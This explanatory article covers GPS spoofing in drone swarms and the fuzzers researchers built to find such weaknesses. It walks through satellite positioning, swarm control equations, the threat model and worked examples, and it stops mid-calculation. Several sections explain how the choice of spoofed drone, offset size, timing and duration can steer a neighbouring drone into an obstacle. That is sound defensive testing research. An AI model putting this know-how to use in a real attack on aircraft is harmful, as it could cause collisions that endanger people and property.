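# GPS spoofing vulnerabilities in drone swarms and how fuzzing finds them

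## Drone swarms, satellite positioning and fuzzing

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate on a mission by exchanging data in flight. Swarms are typically used for deliveries, surveillance, and search and rescue over areas too large for a single aircraft. Outdoors, the drones usually find their positions with the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS spoofing means sending false satellite-navigation signals so that a receiver computes a wrong position. In a swarm, the spoofed drone (the target drone) may report its wrong position to a neighbour whose own GPS is correct (the victim drone). The victim may then steer by that report and hit something, while the target flies on unharmed. Researchers call this kind of weakness a swarm propagation vulnerability.

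Researchers look for GPS spoofing weaknesses in drone swarms by fuzzing, a form of automated testing that runs a system on many varied inputs and watches for failures. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) described the first fuzzer for this purpose. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) added a second, which also finds weaknesses in a control method where the first found none. Both fuzzers test simulated swarms, so designers can run them before flying real drones.

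### How a swarm steers itself

Some swarms take orders from one central computer. If that computer fails, so does the swarm, and for this reason Yao and colleagues studied only distributed swarms, in which every drone works out its own movements. Each drone repeats four steps for as long as it flies:

1. It reads its sensors, chiefly the GPS receiver and an inertial measurement unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes), to obtain its own position and velocity.
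2. It sends these to the other drones by radio and receives theirs.
3. Its control algorithm compares the figures, which gives the distance to each neighbour and the difference in velocity.
4. From those differences it computes a command for its own motors, independently of what the other drones compute.

The command has to serve three goals: reach the destination, avoid collisions, and keep the formation. Each goal contributes a velocity. The first points towards the destination, the second away from any obstacle or drone that is too close, and the third towards neighbours that have drifted too far off. The drone follows the vector sum of the three.

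The arrows often point in different directions. If a tower stands between a drone and its destination, the destination arrow points at the tower, the avoidance arrow points to one side of it, and the formation arrow points towards the distant neighbours, which may be straight through the tower. Designers resolve such conflicts beforehand by tuning the weight of each goal. Near an obstacle, the destination and avoidance goals need to outweigh the formation goal. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, the tuning was good enough that no drone collided with anything as long as every reported position was correct.

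Both control algorithms in those simulations use only GPS readings to avoid collisions. Neither uses a camera or a rangefinder, so if a neighbouring drone reports a wrong position, no other measurement corrects it.

### How GPS works and why spoofing is possible

Every GPS satellite broadcasts a repeating code together with data on its own orbit and clock. A receiver measures how late the code arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, however, which puts every distance off by the same amount. Engineers therefore call the measured quantity a pseudorange. For a satellite *i* at the known position *s*ᵢ, and leaving smaller errors aside, it is

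ρᵢ = |*x* − *s*ᵢ| + *c·b*

where *x* is the receiver's position, *b* its clock error and *c* the speed of light. The position has three coordinates, so with the clock error there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs four satellites to solve for them. The National Academies treat this four-satellite solution as the typical case. With more satellites in view, the receiver computes the position that fits all the pseudoranges best.

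This calculation does not establish where a signal came from. If the delays are wrong but consistent with each other, the equations still have a solution, which gives the wrong position.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, that two properties of the signals make spoofing possible. First, the signals are extremely weak. After travelling more than 20,000 kilometres, they can reach the antenna with a power of −160 decibel-watts, a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, which is well below the receiver's own thermal noise. Second, their civilian format is open, so any manufacturer can build a receiver, but the receiver has little to distinguish a genuine signal from an imitation. Ordinary civilian GPS is neither encrypted nor authenticated, though Europe's Galileo system now authenticates the navigation messages of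 its open service.

GPS jamming exploits only the low power of the signals, overpowering them so that the receiver computes a poor position or none. According to Zeng and colleagues, jamming increases random error, while spoofing introduces a systematic bias. This difference matters for a swarm because a drone that loses its position can raise an alarm and switch to an emergency routine. A spoofed receiver keeps delivering steady, plausible coordinates, which the drone passes to its neighbours as usual. Researchers have spoofed receivers both in the laboratory and outdoors.

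### How large normal GPS error is

The spoofing offset is the distance between the target drone's true position and the false one. The main experiments use offsets of 5 or 10 metres. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2022) justified the 5-metre offset by arguing that it is indistinguishable from the natural error of the receivers on commodity drones. In later papers, they extended the argument to 10 metres and added that most spoofing detectors for single drones ignore offsets in this range to avoid false alarms.

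Measurements support the claim for 5 metres better than for 10. The FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025), from the US aviation regulator, gives the horizontal error at 26 ground stations between July and September 2025, with one reading per second. Five of them show the spread:

| Station | 95% of readings within | 99.99% of readings within |
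|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 1.64 m | 6.17 m |
| Seattle | 1.70 m | 4.13 m |
| Los Angeles | 3.46 m | 6.68 m |
| San José del Cabo | 5.60 m | 14.01 m |
| Honolulu | 7.93 m | 17.77 m |

At 24 of the 26 stations, at least 95% of readings had an error below 5 metres. But a detector that raised an alarm for one reading in twenty would be useless in flight. A detector that tolerated errors up to the 99.99% level would miss an offset of 5 metres at 19 stations and an offset of 10 metres at only three. More recent figures from Britain look similar. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Performance Quarterly Report 2 (April to June 2026)* (Copple, 2026), prepared for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, reports a 95% horizontal error below 5 metres at Nottingham.

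These are fixed monitoring stations, and a small receiver on a drone among buildings will often be less accurate. The US government's page *GPS Accuracy* gives smartphone accuracy as within about 4.9 metres under open sky, and worse near buildings, bridges and trees. So 10 metres may still pass for ordinary error in a city street, though this is less plausible over open ground.

The official limits allow larger errors than those measured. They permit a 95% horizontal error of 8 metres as a global average and 15 metres at the worst site, counting only errors from the satellites and their signals. Yao and colleagues cite the 2008 edition of the standard for what they call the standard GPS offset. According to the government's list of *Performance Standards & Specifications*, an April 2020 edition supersedes it. Copple gives the older limits as 9 and 17 metres. The difference between the editions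 is too small to settle the argument.

Comparing the offset to normal error has a further problem, because a swarm steers by the differences between positions. Two receivers a few metres apart share much of their error, since the signals reach both through nearly the same stretch of atmosphere. Precision positioning uses this by having a base station at a known point measure the shared error and send corrections to a nearby drone. When one drone subtracts a neighbour's position from its own, the shared error largely cancels, but a spoofing offset in only one of them remains. Five metres can therefore be an unremarkable error in one drone's position and still be a large error in the gap between two drones.

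### Conventional fuzzing

The best-known fuzzers test programs that read files. Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop* describes one of them, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). AFL starts with a queue of valid inputs supplied by the tester, such as a small picture if the program is an image viewer. It takes an input from the queue and trims it as far as it can without changing the program's behaviour. It then makes many altered copies, or mutations, and runs the program on each one.

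AFL improves on random guessing by using feedback. Before the test, a special compiler inserts instructions into the program that record which jumps between blocks of code each run takes. If a mutated input triggers a jump that no earlier input triggered, AFL adds that input to its queue for further mutation. By building up small changes, the search can reach parts of the program that blind mutation would rarely reach. This is called coverage-guided fuzzing because the feedback is how much of the code the inputs have covered.

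AFL records a failure when the operating system kills the program with a fatal signal, often because the program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. It also saves inputs that make the program hang, which by default means running for longer than about one second. A single pass through the queue can take from a couple of hours to a week. The AFL repository has been read-only since March 2024, but the method is still in use. The documentation of its successor, AFL++, describes the same loop under the heading *The afl-fuzz approach*.

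### From program crashes to collisions

A drone can fly into a tower without triggering what AFL counts as a crash, because its software can run exactly as written until impact, with no memory error or fatal signal. Code coverage also gives little guidance, because much the same lines execute whether the drone clears the tower by four metres or by ten centimetres.

Zalewski points to a partial remedy, in which testers build a check into the program and make it stop on purpose when the check fails. For example, they can make a compression library stop if an unpacked file differs from the original. For a vehicle, someone has to define what counts as failure in the physical world.

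*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) presents a fuzzer that tests single vehicles against safety policies taken from their documentation. One policy concerns the emergency parachute in ArduPilot, a widely used drone control program. The parachute may open only if the motors are armed, the drone is not in one of two acrobatic flight modes, it is not climbing, and it is above a minimum altitude. Kim and colleagues translate such policies into metric temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at given times, so that a computer can check them at every moment of a simulated flight.

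PGFuzz computes how far the vehicle is from breaking a policy. The distance is positive while the policy holds and negative once the vehicle violates it. PGFuzz runs the control software in a simulator, varies the pilot's commands, the configuration settings and conditions such as wind, and uses the change in distance to choose the next inputs. To keep the search small, it first works out which inputs can affect a given policy and varies only those. When it finds a violation, it removes the inputs that did not contribute to it, so that a developer can see the cause.

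PGFuzz tested three control programs (ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi) against 56 policies and found 156 previously unknown bugs in 48 hours. The developers acknowledged 106 of them. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier tools for such vehicles could not have found 128 of the 156. One bug involved the parachute. ArduPilot did not properly check three of the four conditions for releasing it, so a drone could release its parachute while climbing and then fall to the ground.

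Kim and colleagues excluded sensor spoofing because they reasoned that its root cause lies in the hardware, outside the control program, and that effective detectors already exist. This reasoning is fair for a lone drone but less so for a swarm. In a swarm, the false position enters through one drone's receiver, but the collision results from how another drone's control algorithm weighs its goals, which is a matter of software design. Detectors may also fail to flag a position offset that is harmless to the spoofed drone itself.

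A swarm fuzzer uses PGFuzz's central idea of guiding the search by a distance to failure. Here that distance is the victim drone's clearance, meaning its closest distance to the obstacle or drone it might hit. The fuzzer varies which drone has the false position, whether the offset points left or right, when the spoofing starts and how long it lasts, rather than the bytes of a file. It also picks the victim drone whose clearance it will try to reduce. Yao and colleagues call a combination of target (spoofed) drone, victim drone and offset direction a seed.

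Time is the main constraint. One simulated mission takes about 120 seconds, roughly a hundred times AFL's default limit for a hang. Yao and colleagues allowed at most 20 flights per seed, or 40 minutes, because further flights found hardly any new vulnerabilities. A swarm of five drones has 20 ordered pairs of target and victim, and two spoofing directions for each pair make 40 seeds. Using all 20 flights on every seed would take about 27 hours. Fifteen drones give 420 seeds, which would take almost 12 days for a single mission on a single simulator. Simulation is too slow for the random mutation that file fuzzers repeat millions of times, so a useful swarm fuzzer has to pick promising seeds early and get from each seed to a collision in few flights.

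### The threat model

Security studies start with a threat model, which defines what an attacker knows and can do. In the 2026 paper by Yao and colleagues, the attacker can only spoof the GPS of one drone in the swarm. The attacker knows the obstacle's location, the swarm's planned trajectory and its control algorithm, but cannot add a drone or read or alter the messages between drones, which may be encrypted. The aim is to make a drone collide with an obstacle or another drone. Crashes of the target drone do not count as successes, because the studies are about harm that spreads.

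The 2023 paper has a narrower version. It considers only collisions with an obstacle and does not list the trajectory as something the attacker knows.

This attacker has little access but a great deal of information. Yao and colleagues defend the assumption that she knows the trajectory by noting that operators test most missions in a simulator first, and that an attacker could infer the route from the simulation data. This assumes she can get the data. A designer testing his own swarm already has the route, the obstacle map and the algorithm. A vulnerability found under these assumptions shows that a certain false position at a certain time would cause a collision in the simulator, but not how likely anyone is to cause that collision.

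A GPS spoofing attack on one drone in a swarm depends above all on false signals reaching that drone without affecting its neighbours. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where the software adds an offset to one drone's GPS reading. Outdoors, radio signals spread and the drones may fly only a few metres apart, so the false signals may reach neighbouring drones too.

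## How one false position moves other drones

Yao and colleagues (2026) trace swarm propagation vulnerabilities to how control algorithms balance their goals. A false position can upset this balance, which normally keeps every drone clear of obstacles. They count both collisions and cases in which the victim drone stops making progress towards its destination.

How far an error spreads depends on the formulas a drone uses to turn its neighbours' positions into a command. Yao and colleagues tested two sets of formulas, here called the flocking algorithm and the potential-field algorithm.

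### The flocking algorithm

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, published the flocking algorithm and flew it outdoors on 30 quadcopters without central control. Yao and colleagues call it the Vicsek algorithm, after Tamás Vicsek, the last of its six authors. Each drone *i* computes a desired velocity *V*ᵢ as a sum:

*V*ᵢ = *v*₀·*h*ᵢ + Σⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ + Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ + Σₛ *O*ᵢₛ

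The index *j* runs over the other drones, and *s* over obstacles and the walls of the flight area. If the sum exceeds the maximum speed, the drone shortens it without changing its direction.

The travel term *v*₀·*h*ᵢ multiplies the preferred speed, *v*₀, by the drone's current direction of flight, *h*ᵢ, and does not include a destination.

*R*ᵢⱼ is repulsion, which works like a spring that can only push:

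*R*ᵢⱼ = *p*·(*r*₀ − *r*ᵢⱼ)·*e*ᵢⱼ if *r*ᵢⱼ < *r*₀, otherwise 0

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two drones, *r*₀ is the distance at which repulsion begins, *p* is the strength of the repulsion, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the unit vector pointing from *j* to *i*. If *p* is 0.1 per second and *r*₀ is 20 metres, a neighbour 15 metres away adds a push of 0.5 m/s.

*A*ᵢⱼ is velocity alignment. It reduces the difference between two drones' velocities when that difference is too large for the distance between them:

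*A*ᵢⱼ = *C*·(*w*ᵢⱼ − *m*ᵢⱼ)·(*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ)/*w*ᵢⱼ if *w*ᵢⱼ > *m*ᵢⱼ, otherwise 0

*v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the drones' velocities, *w*ᵢⱼ is the size of the difference between them, *C* is the strength of the correction, and *m*ᵢⱼ is the largest difference allowed. (The printed equation subtracts the velocities in the opposite order, which would drive them further apart. The sign here follows the paper's description in words.) The allowed difference comes from a braking curve:

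*m*ᵢⱼ = max(*m*₀, *D*(*r*ᵢⱼ − *r*₁))

*D*(*x*) = 0 if *x* ≤ 0; *q·x* if 0 < *q·x* < *a*/*q*; √(2*ax* − *a*²/*q*²) beyond that

*D*(*x*) is the speed from which a drone can brake smoothly within the distance *x*, given a preferred acceleration *a* and a constant *q* that sets how gently it comes to rest. The constant *r*₁ is the distance from the neighbour at which the braking should end, and *m*₀ is a small velocity difference that the algorithm always allows. Drones may therefore fly at quite different velocities when they are far apart, but must match to within *m*₀ when they are close.

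*O*ᵢₛ makes the drone avoid obstacles. The algorithm places a virtual drone at the point of the obstacle nearest to the real one and gives it a velocity *v*ₛ directed away from the obstacle. The real drone then aligns its velocity with the virtual one:

*O*ᵢₛ = (*w*ᵢₛ − *D*(*r*ᵢₛ − *r*₂))·(*v*ₛ − *v*ᵢ)/*w*ᵢₛ if *w*ᵢₛ > *D*(*r*ᵢₛ − *r*₂), otherwise 0

*r*ᵢₛ is the distance to the obstacle point, *w*ᵢₛ is the size of the velocity difference, and *r*₂ is the stopping distance. The braking curve has its own values of *a* and *q* for obstacles.

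A drone uses a neighbour's position only to calculate the repulsion and the allowed velocity difference. A victim drone calculates its distance to the obstacle from its own position, which is correct, so its avoidance term stays correct. But the neighbour's false position changes the terms that depend on the neighbour, and the motors follow the sum of all the terms, so the drone can still steer wrongly.

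The algorithm has 11 adjustable constants. Vásárhelyi and colleagues set them with an evolutionary search over 150 generations, using ten-minute simulations of 100 drones with noise and a one-second communication delay. The search produced gentle repulsion over a long range rather than hard repulsion at close range. As a result, a position error of a few metres changes each neighbour's command only a little but may affect many of them.

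The real flights used still stronger repulsion as a precaution. Nearest neighbours flew 12 to 30 metres apart on average and never came closer than about 5 metres, despite positioning errors of 2 to 3 metres. So the algorithm can cope with ordinary GPS error if the drones keep enough distance. The flights did not test a steady error of 5 or 10 metres in a single drone.

### The potential-field algorithm

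A potential field assigns an energy to every arrangement of the drones, lowest where the spacing is right, and each drone moves so as to reduce it. Yao and colleagues cite Olfati-Saber and Murray (2002), in *Distributed cooperative control of multiple vehicle formations using structural potential functions*, who derived the energy from the distances that a chosen formation prescribes. The simulator in which Yao and colleagues ran the algorithm cites a later theory, which Olfati-Saber (2004), in *Flocking for Multi-Agent Dynamic Systems*, developed for flocks without a prescribed formation. The later version is therefore the better guide to what they tested. Its command is an acceleration *u*ᵢ:

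*u*ᵢ = Σⱼ *f*(*r*ᵢⱼ)·*n*ᵢⱼ + Σⱼ *k*ᵢⱼ·(*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ) + *o*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ

The arrow *n*ᵢⱼ has length one and points from drone *i* to drone *j*. The function *f* is negative when the neighbour is too close, which gives a push, and positive when it is too far away, which gives a pull. The second sum brings velocities into agreement, with a weight *k*ᵢⱼ that falls to zero with distance. *o*ᵢ is the response to obstacles, again through virtual drones on their surfaces, and *g*ᵢ steers towards a moving reference point with position *x*₀ and velocity *v*₀:

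*g*ᵢ = −*c*₁·(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀) − *c*₂·(*v*ᵢ − *v*₀)

where *x*ᵢ is the drone's position and *c*₁ and *c*₂ set how strongly it follows.

Apart from a cut-off at long range, the push and pull have the form

*f* = ½·[(α + β)·(*z* + *c*)/√(1 + (*z* + *c*)²) + (α − β)]

where *z* is the amount by which the distance exceeds the desired spacing, measured on a slightly smoothed scale. The constant *c* = (β − α)/(2√(αβ)) makes the force zero at exactly the right spacing. As *z* grows, the pull approaches α and never exceeds it. At the other extreme the push approaches β, which is at least as large as α. Beyond the interaction range, the cut-off reduces the force to zero.

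In this formula, a larger spoofing offset is not always more dangerous. It increases the pull only up to α, and an offset that places the target drone outside the interaction range removes the pull altogether.

### SwarmLab and the missing pull

*SwarmLab* (Soria, Schiano and Floreano, 2020) describes a MATLAB swarm simulator that includes adapted versions of both algorithms. It can model each drone as a quadcopter with realistic dynamics or, to save computing time, as a moving point. A drone's neighbours are either all drones within a set radius or a set number of the nearest ones. Both algorithms treat obstacles as virtual drones. *Effect of Sensory Faults within Robot Swarms* (Coppens, 2022) points out that obstacle positions come directly from the map, with no simulated distance sensor.

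SwarmLab users can direct a swarm's flight by replacing the velocity agreement between neighbours with a migration term, which corrects any departure from a given velocity. Soria and colleagues list noise and communication delays as future work, so in the published simulator each drone learns its neighbours' exact positions immediately. This makes it easy to attribute a collision to a false position, but it leaves out disturbances that a real swarm meets on every flight.

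Yao and colleagues' explanation of swarm propagation vulnerabilities relies on attraction between drones that are too far apart. In the potential-field algorithm, this attraction comes from *f*. Vásárhelyi and colleagues write that long-range attraction is not explicitly part of their published flocking algorithm, which instead keeps the flock together with virtual walls around the flight area. Soria and colleagues describe their adaptation of that algorithm in terms of repulsion, alignment, self-propulsion and friction, and do not mention attraction.

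Neither fuzzing paper gives a formula for the pull. Setting up the fuzzer's code involves replacing several SwarmLab files, including the one that computes velocities for the flocking algorithm. According to Yao and colleagues, the changes record the swarm's state. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the pull was already in SwarmLab's code or came with the replacement files. Either way, the simulated algorithm appears to differ from the one that flew on 30 drones in the term that carries the error, so results for one do not automatically apply to the other.

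A false position could still spread under the published equations, because it can weaken or remove the repulsion between drones. Suppose two drones are close enough to repel each other, and one reports a position 5 metres further away than it is. The other is then repelled less strongly and drifts towards it, much as if something had pulled it. Unlike a pull that grows with distance, this effect cannot exceed the original repulsion, and it does not occur between drones that were already out of repulsion range.

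### The five-drone example

Yao and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with five simulated drones on a delivery flight under the flocking algorithm. An obstacle stands between drone 5 and the destination, and the algorithm steers drone 5 around one side. Drones 1 and 2 repel each other because they are close together, while drones 1 and 5 attract each other because they are far apart. When the drones have correct position data, all five get past the obstacle.

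Then drone 4 receives a false GPS position and reports it to the others. The distance between drones 4 and 5 appears to grow, so the algorithm adds a pull between them. For drone 5, that pull points back towards the obstacle. Drone 5's avoidance term still pushes it away from the obstacle, but the other terms combined are stronger, and the drone hits the obstacle. The same kind of collision occurred in other missions with offsets of 5 and 10 metres.

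Whether an offset does harm depends on its direction and on which drone is spoofed. In a second example, drone 1 passes an obstacle on the left and drone 2 passes it on the right. If spoofing shifts drone 1's reported position to the right, drone 1 seems too close to drone 2, so drone 2 moves away, further from the obstacle. If spoofing shifts drone 2's reported position to the right instead, the gap seems too wide, and drone 1 moves towards the obstacle to close it, which can endanger it.

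### The false report and the target's correction

Yao and colleagues use "deviates" for two different events. In the first, the target drone's reported position immediately jumps by the spoofing offset while the drone itself is still where it was. Its neighbours react at their next control step.

The target drone then moves to correct an error that does not exist, because it computes its own commands from the same false position. If that position is 5 metres too far to the right, the drone flies left until its reported position fits the formation again. By then it is actually up to 5 metres out of place.

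Suppose the target drone's left neighbour is at the normal spacing of 16 metres. Spoofing first raises the reported distance to 21 metres, and both drones move to close the gap. If the target does all the correcting, the reported distance returns to 16 metres while the true distance falls to 11. The neighbour is no longer pulled toward the target, but neither drone can detect that they are too close. Tests that count only victim drones ignore any collision between the target and its neighbour, though an operator would care about it just as much.

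When the spoofing stops, the reported position jumps back by 5 metres, causing a second disturbance in the opposite direction. The neighbour now has the target's true distance, 11 metres, and may move to restore the spacing.

Both algorithms compute every command from reported positions and velocities, and the target drone uses the same false position that it sends out. If the offset is constant and the target's velocity reading stays correct, the other drones fly exactly as they would if the target had really jumped sideways when the spoofing began and jumped back when it ended. The swarm's vulnerability therefore depends on how well it recovers when one member is suddenly out of place.

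### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A victim drone is 2.5 metres from an obstacle, which pushes it away at 1.0 m/s. The target drone is on the far side of the obstacle. The formation pull draws the victim towards the target at 0.2 m/s for each metre of separation beyond 15 metres. Their true separation is 16 metres.

| Spoofing offset | Reported separation | Pull towards obstacle | Resulting motion | Time to close 2.5 m |
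|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.8 m/s away | never |
| 5 m | 21 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s towards | 12.5 s |
| 10 m | 26 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s towards | about 2 s |

The victim reverses direction once the pull exceeds 1.0 m/s, which requires an offset of more than 4 metres. Just above that threshold, doubling the offset from 5 to 10 metres makes the approach six times as fast.

The table keeps the push and the pull constant, but both would change in flight. The pull weakens by 0.2 m/s for every metre the victim gets closer to the target drone. With the 5-metre offset, the push and pull then balance after the victim has moved 1 metre, so it stops 1.5 metres short of the obstacle. With the 10-metre offset, it still collides after about 2.7 seconds.

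A real avoidance term also pushes harder as the drone gets closer to the obstacle. If the push in this example grew by more than 0.28 m/s for each metre of clearance lost, even the 10-metre offset would not cause a collision. So the rate at which the push grows near an obstacle can matter more than its strength further out.

A drone's forward motion also affects whether it hits the obstacle. In the main simulations of the flocking algorithm, the swarm covers 233.5 metres in about 120 seconds, or roughly 2 m/s. At that speed, a drone flies 4 metres in 2 seconds but about 25 metres in 12.5 seconds, so over the longer time it may well pass the obstacle before it drifts far enough to hit it. The example also leaves out inertia, although a drone moving away at 0.8 m/s needs time to stop and turn back.

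### Why timing and duration matter

If the spoofing is too short to cause a collision, the victim drone drifts towards the obstacle but still passes on its original side. With a longer duration, it hits the obstacle. If the spoofing lasts longer still, the victim crosses in front of the obstacle and passes on the other side, and its clearance grows again. A dangerous offset can therefore look harmless in a test that uses the wrong duration. Yao and colleagues base both their search methods on this relationship between duration and clearance.

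The start time matters because the same sideways drift has more time to add up when it begins early. For example, in a five-drone mission described in the documentation of the fuzzer's code, drone 4 had a 5-metre offset for 18 seconds, starting 4.1 seconds into the flight. The spoofing reduced drone 5's clearance from the obstacle from 5.7 metres to 0.5 metres, which the program recorded as a collision. This happened at about 45 seconds, roughly 23 seconds after the spoofing ended.

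The clearance fell by 5.2 metres, slightly more than the offset. A simple model of a settled formation predicts a much smaller effect. The model assumes that all drones in a swarm of *n* pull on each other equally, in proportion to how far they are out of place. After one reported position jumps by a distance *d*, the swarm settles with every other drone shifted by *d*/*n*, because the target drone makes most of the correction. With five drones and a 5-metre offset, each of the other drones shifts by 1 metre, and the shift disappears once the spoofing stops.

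The simulated swarm was probably far from settled when the spoofing began, because its drones start at random places within a range of 50 metres and may still have been moving into position. An average sideways drift of only 0.13 m/s from then until the collision would account for the whole 5.2 metres. This explanation fits the figures, but the documentation includes no analysis of the run to confirm it.

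The delay also complicates the explanation that a false pull overpowers the avoidance term beside the obstacle in the five-drone example. In the documented run, every position was correct for the last 23 seconds, so an investigator who checked only the GPS readings at the time of the collision would find nothing wrong. The spoofing had put the drones into an arrangement from which the algorithm steered drone 5 into the obstacle using accurate data. A swarm that reached the same arrangement and velocities another way, such as after a gust of wind, would crash too. A designer could therefore look for such arrangements by varying the drones' positions and velocities in mid-flight, without simulating any spoofing.

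### What theorems prove about one faulty member

Mathematicians have studied groups with a faulty member for decades, mostly as a problem of agreement. In Byzantine agreement, a faulty member may send different messages to different recipients, and the others have to settle on one version. With ordinary unsigned messages, a group needs at least four members to withstand one faulty member. Yao and colleagues argue that such methods do not help here, since every drone receives the same false position from the target and the swarm already agrees on it. They are right as far as agreement goes, because these methods guarantee only that the sound members adopt the same report, whether or not it is true.

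Resilient consensus also covers a member that sends the same false value to everyone. Suppose the drones have to agree on a common altitude. Each drone repeatedly averages its own value with those of its neighbours, after discarding the highest and lowest values it received. If at most one neighbour is faulty, its value is either discarded or lies between two values from non-faulty neighbours. The non-faulty drones' values therefore stay within the range of their starting values, and if the network has enough connections, they converge on a common value.

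The proof requires a quantity on which all drones should agree, such as altitude or heading, whereas their positions should differ. Only drone 4 measures its own position, so its neighbours have nothing to check its report against. A drone could limit the influence of a single false position by discarding the strongest pull it computes from any neighbour, but it could not safely discard the strongest push, which may come from a drone it is about to hit. Staying within the range of the sound values does not prevent collisions either, since an obstacle can stand between two sound drones.

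Olfati-Saber proved that, in free space, a flock under the potential-field algorithm stays together, its velocities converge, and no drones collide if the energy of the initial arrangement is below a certain threshold. The proof assumes correct positions, but it still partly applies when one drone's reported position has a constant offset. The swarm behaves as if the target drone had jumped, so from that moment on the theorem applies to the reported positions, with the energy that the jump added. If the total energy remains below the threshold, no two victim drones collide. The theorem does not guarantee this for the target drone, because its true position differs from the reported one.

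The result does not extend to the missions in which Yao and colleagues found collisions. Olfati-Saber comprehensively analysed his two algorithms for free space, but the simulated missions all contain obstacles. The 2026 study found victims that stopped or crossed each other's paths while avoiding obstacles. The proof also requires the forces between drones to be mutual. SwarmLab's option to count only a set number of nearest neighbours breaks this condition, because drone 1 can be among drone 2's nearest neighbours when drone 2 is not among drone 1's.

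The flocking algorithm has no comparable theorem. Vásárhyelyi and colleagues name the lack of a rigorous stability analysis as a shortcoming of their study. They instead tested the algorithm in 100 randomised simulations for each flight speed. Drones still collided occasionally in those simulations without any spoofing, with settings optimised for speeds of 4 to 8 m/s.

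## Simulation experiments: a graph-based fuzzer

Simulations provide the evidence on how often a swarm crashes when it flies around obstacles and one drone reports a false position, because no theorem covers this case.

### The 2022 poster

The first experiments appeared in a three-page conference poster. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2022), in *May the Swarm Be With You*, simulated five drones under the flocking algorithm, with one obstacle on the way to their destination. They ran 100 missions with a 5-metre spoofing offset and 100 with a 10-metre offset. Their program, SwarmSensorFuzzer, kept the offset constant and adjusted the spoofing time until a victim drone hit the obstacle. It had no graph for ranking drones, and the poster does not explain how the program picked the target and the victim.

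The abstract gives overall success rates of 76.67% and 93.33%. In fact these figures apply only to missions in which the victim would have passed within 5 metres of the obstacle anyway:

| Clearance without spoofing | Success, 5 m offset | Success, 10 m offset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 76.67% | 93.33% |
| 5 to 10 m | 15.94% | 39.13% |

The poster does not give the number of missions in each row, but the percentages match 23 and 28 successes in 30 missions for the upper row, and 11 and 27 in 69 for the lower. If those counts are right, the overall success rates were about 34% and 56%.

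Clearance made a large difference. Below 3 metres, every mission ended in a crash with either offset. A 5-metre offset still caused some crashes when the clearance was more than 5 metres, so those victims moved sideways by more than the offset. Yao and colleagues left this amplification for later work. A slow drift that continues after the spoofing ends, as in the documented five-drone mission, could explain it.

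### How SwarmFuzzGraph picks a target and a victim

SwarmFuzzGraph, which Yao and colleagues published in 2023, takes three inputs: the control algorithm, the mission (the number of drones and the obstacle's location) and the spoofing offset. The offset is horizontal and stays constant during spoofing. Each test flight combines a seed (target, victim and direction) with a start time and duration for the spoofing.

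The fuzzer first flies the mission without spoofing. If no drone collides, it stores every drone's position throughout the flight, every drone's clearance from the obstacle, and the length of the mission.

The fuzzer then builds what Yao and colleagues call a Swarm Vulnerability Graph, in which each drone is a node. It takes the drones' positions from the moment in the stored flight when they were closest together on average, because they influence each other most then. If a false position in drone *j* would move drone *i* closer to the obstacle, the fuzzer draws an arrow from *i* to *j*. It builds a separate graph for each spoofing direction.

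The fuzzer infers these movements from the swarm's goals, without simulating them. A victim follows a target that seems too far away and backs off from one that seems too close.

An offset to the right moves the victim to the right under both rules. If the target is on the victim's right, the gap seems to widen and the victim follows. If the target is on its left, the gap seems to shrink and the victim backs away. So if we consider only sideways motion, an offset to the right endangers every drone that passes the obstacle on the left, whichever drone is the target. The arrows alone are therefore little help in choosing a target, and the choice depends on their weights.

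The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the cosine of an angle α in a right triangle between the two drones. Yao and colleagues define α in a drawing. The most natural reading is the angle between the line joining the drones and the sideways direction of the offset:

*w*ᵢⱼ = cos α = sideways gap / distance

A cosine makes sense here because a small offset *d* changes the distance between two drones by about *d*·cos α, which is the whole offset if they fly side by side and hardly any of it if one flies directly behind the other. Yao and colleagues want the weight to be smaller for drones that are far apart, but on this reading it depends only on the angle, so two drones flying side by side have a weight of 1 whether they are 10 or 50 metres apart.

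To turn the weights into a ranking, the fuzzer uses PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised for web pages. The score of drone *j* is

*P*(*j*) = (1 − δ)/*n* + δ·Σᵢ *P*(*i*)·*w*ᵢⱼ/*W*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of drones and *W*ᵢ is the total weight of the arrows leaving drone *i*. Each drone shares out its own score among the drones that endanger it, in proportion to the weights. A drone with no outgoing arrows normally shares its score equally among all. The damping factor δ is usually 0.85, though Yao and colleagues do not give their value. A drone scores highly if it endangers many others, especially if those others have high scores themselves.

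The fuzzer calculates PageRank twice, once on the original graph to score each drone as a target, and once on the transposed graph, with every arrow reversed, to score it as a victim.

Finally, the fuzzer sorts the victims by clearance, smallest first. For each victim and direction, it picks the target with the highest sum of the two scores. A swarm of *n* drones therefore has at most 2*n* seeds. For 15 drones, that is 30 seeds instead of 420, which cuts the longest possible search from almost 12 days to 20 hours.

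### A small graph worked by hand

Suppose drones A, B and C are approaching an obstacle. B is 9 metres to the right of A and 12 metres ahead of it. C is level with B and 7 metres to its right. A will pass 12 metres to the left of the obstacle, B 3 metres to the left, and C 4 metres to the right.

An offset to the right endangers A and B, which gives four arrows:

- A to B: 9/15 = 0.6
- A to C: 16/20 = 0.8
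- B to A: 9/15 = 0.6
- B to C: 7/7 = 1

No arrow leaves C, because moving right takes it away from the obstacle. With δ = 0.85, the scores as targets satisfy

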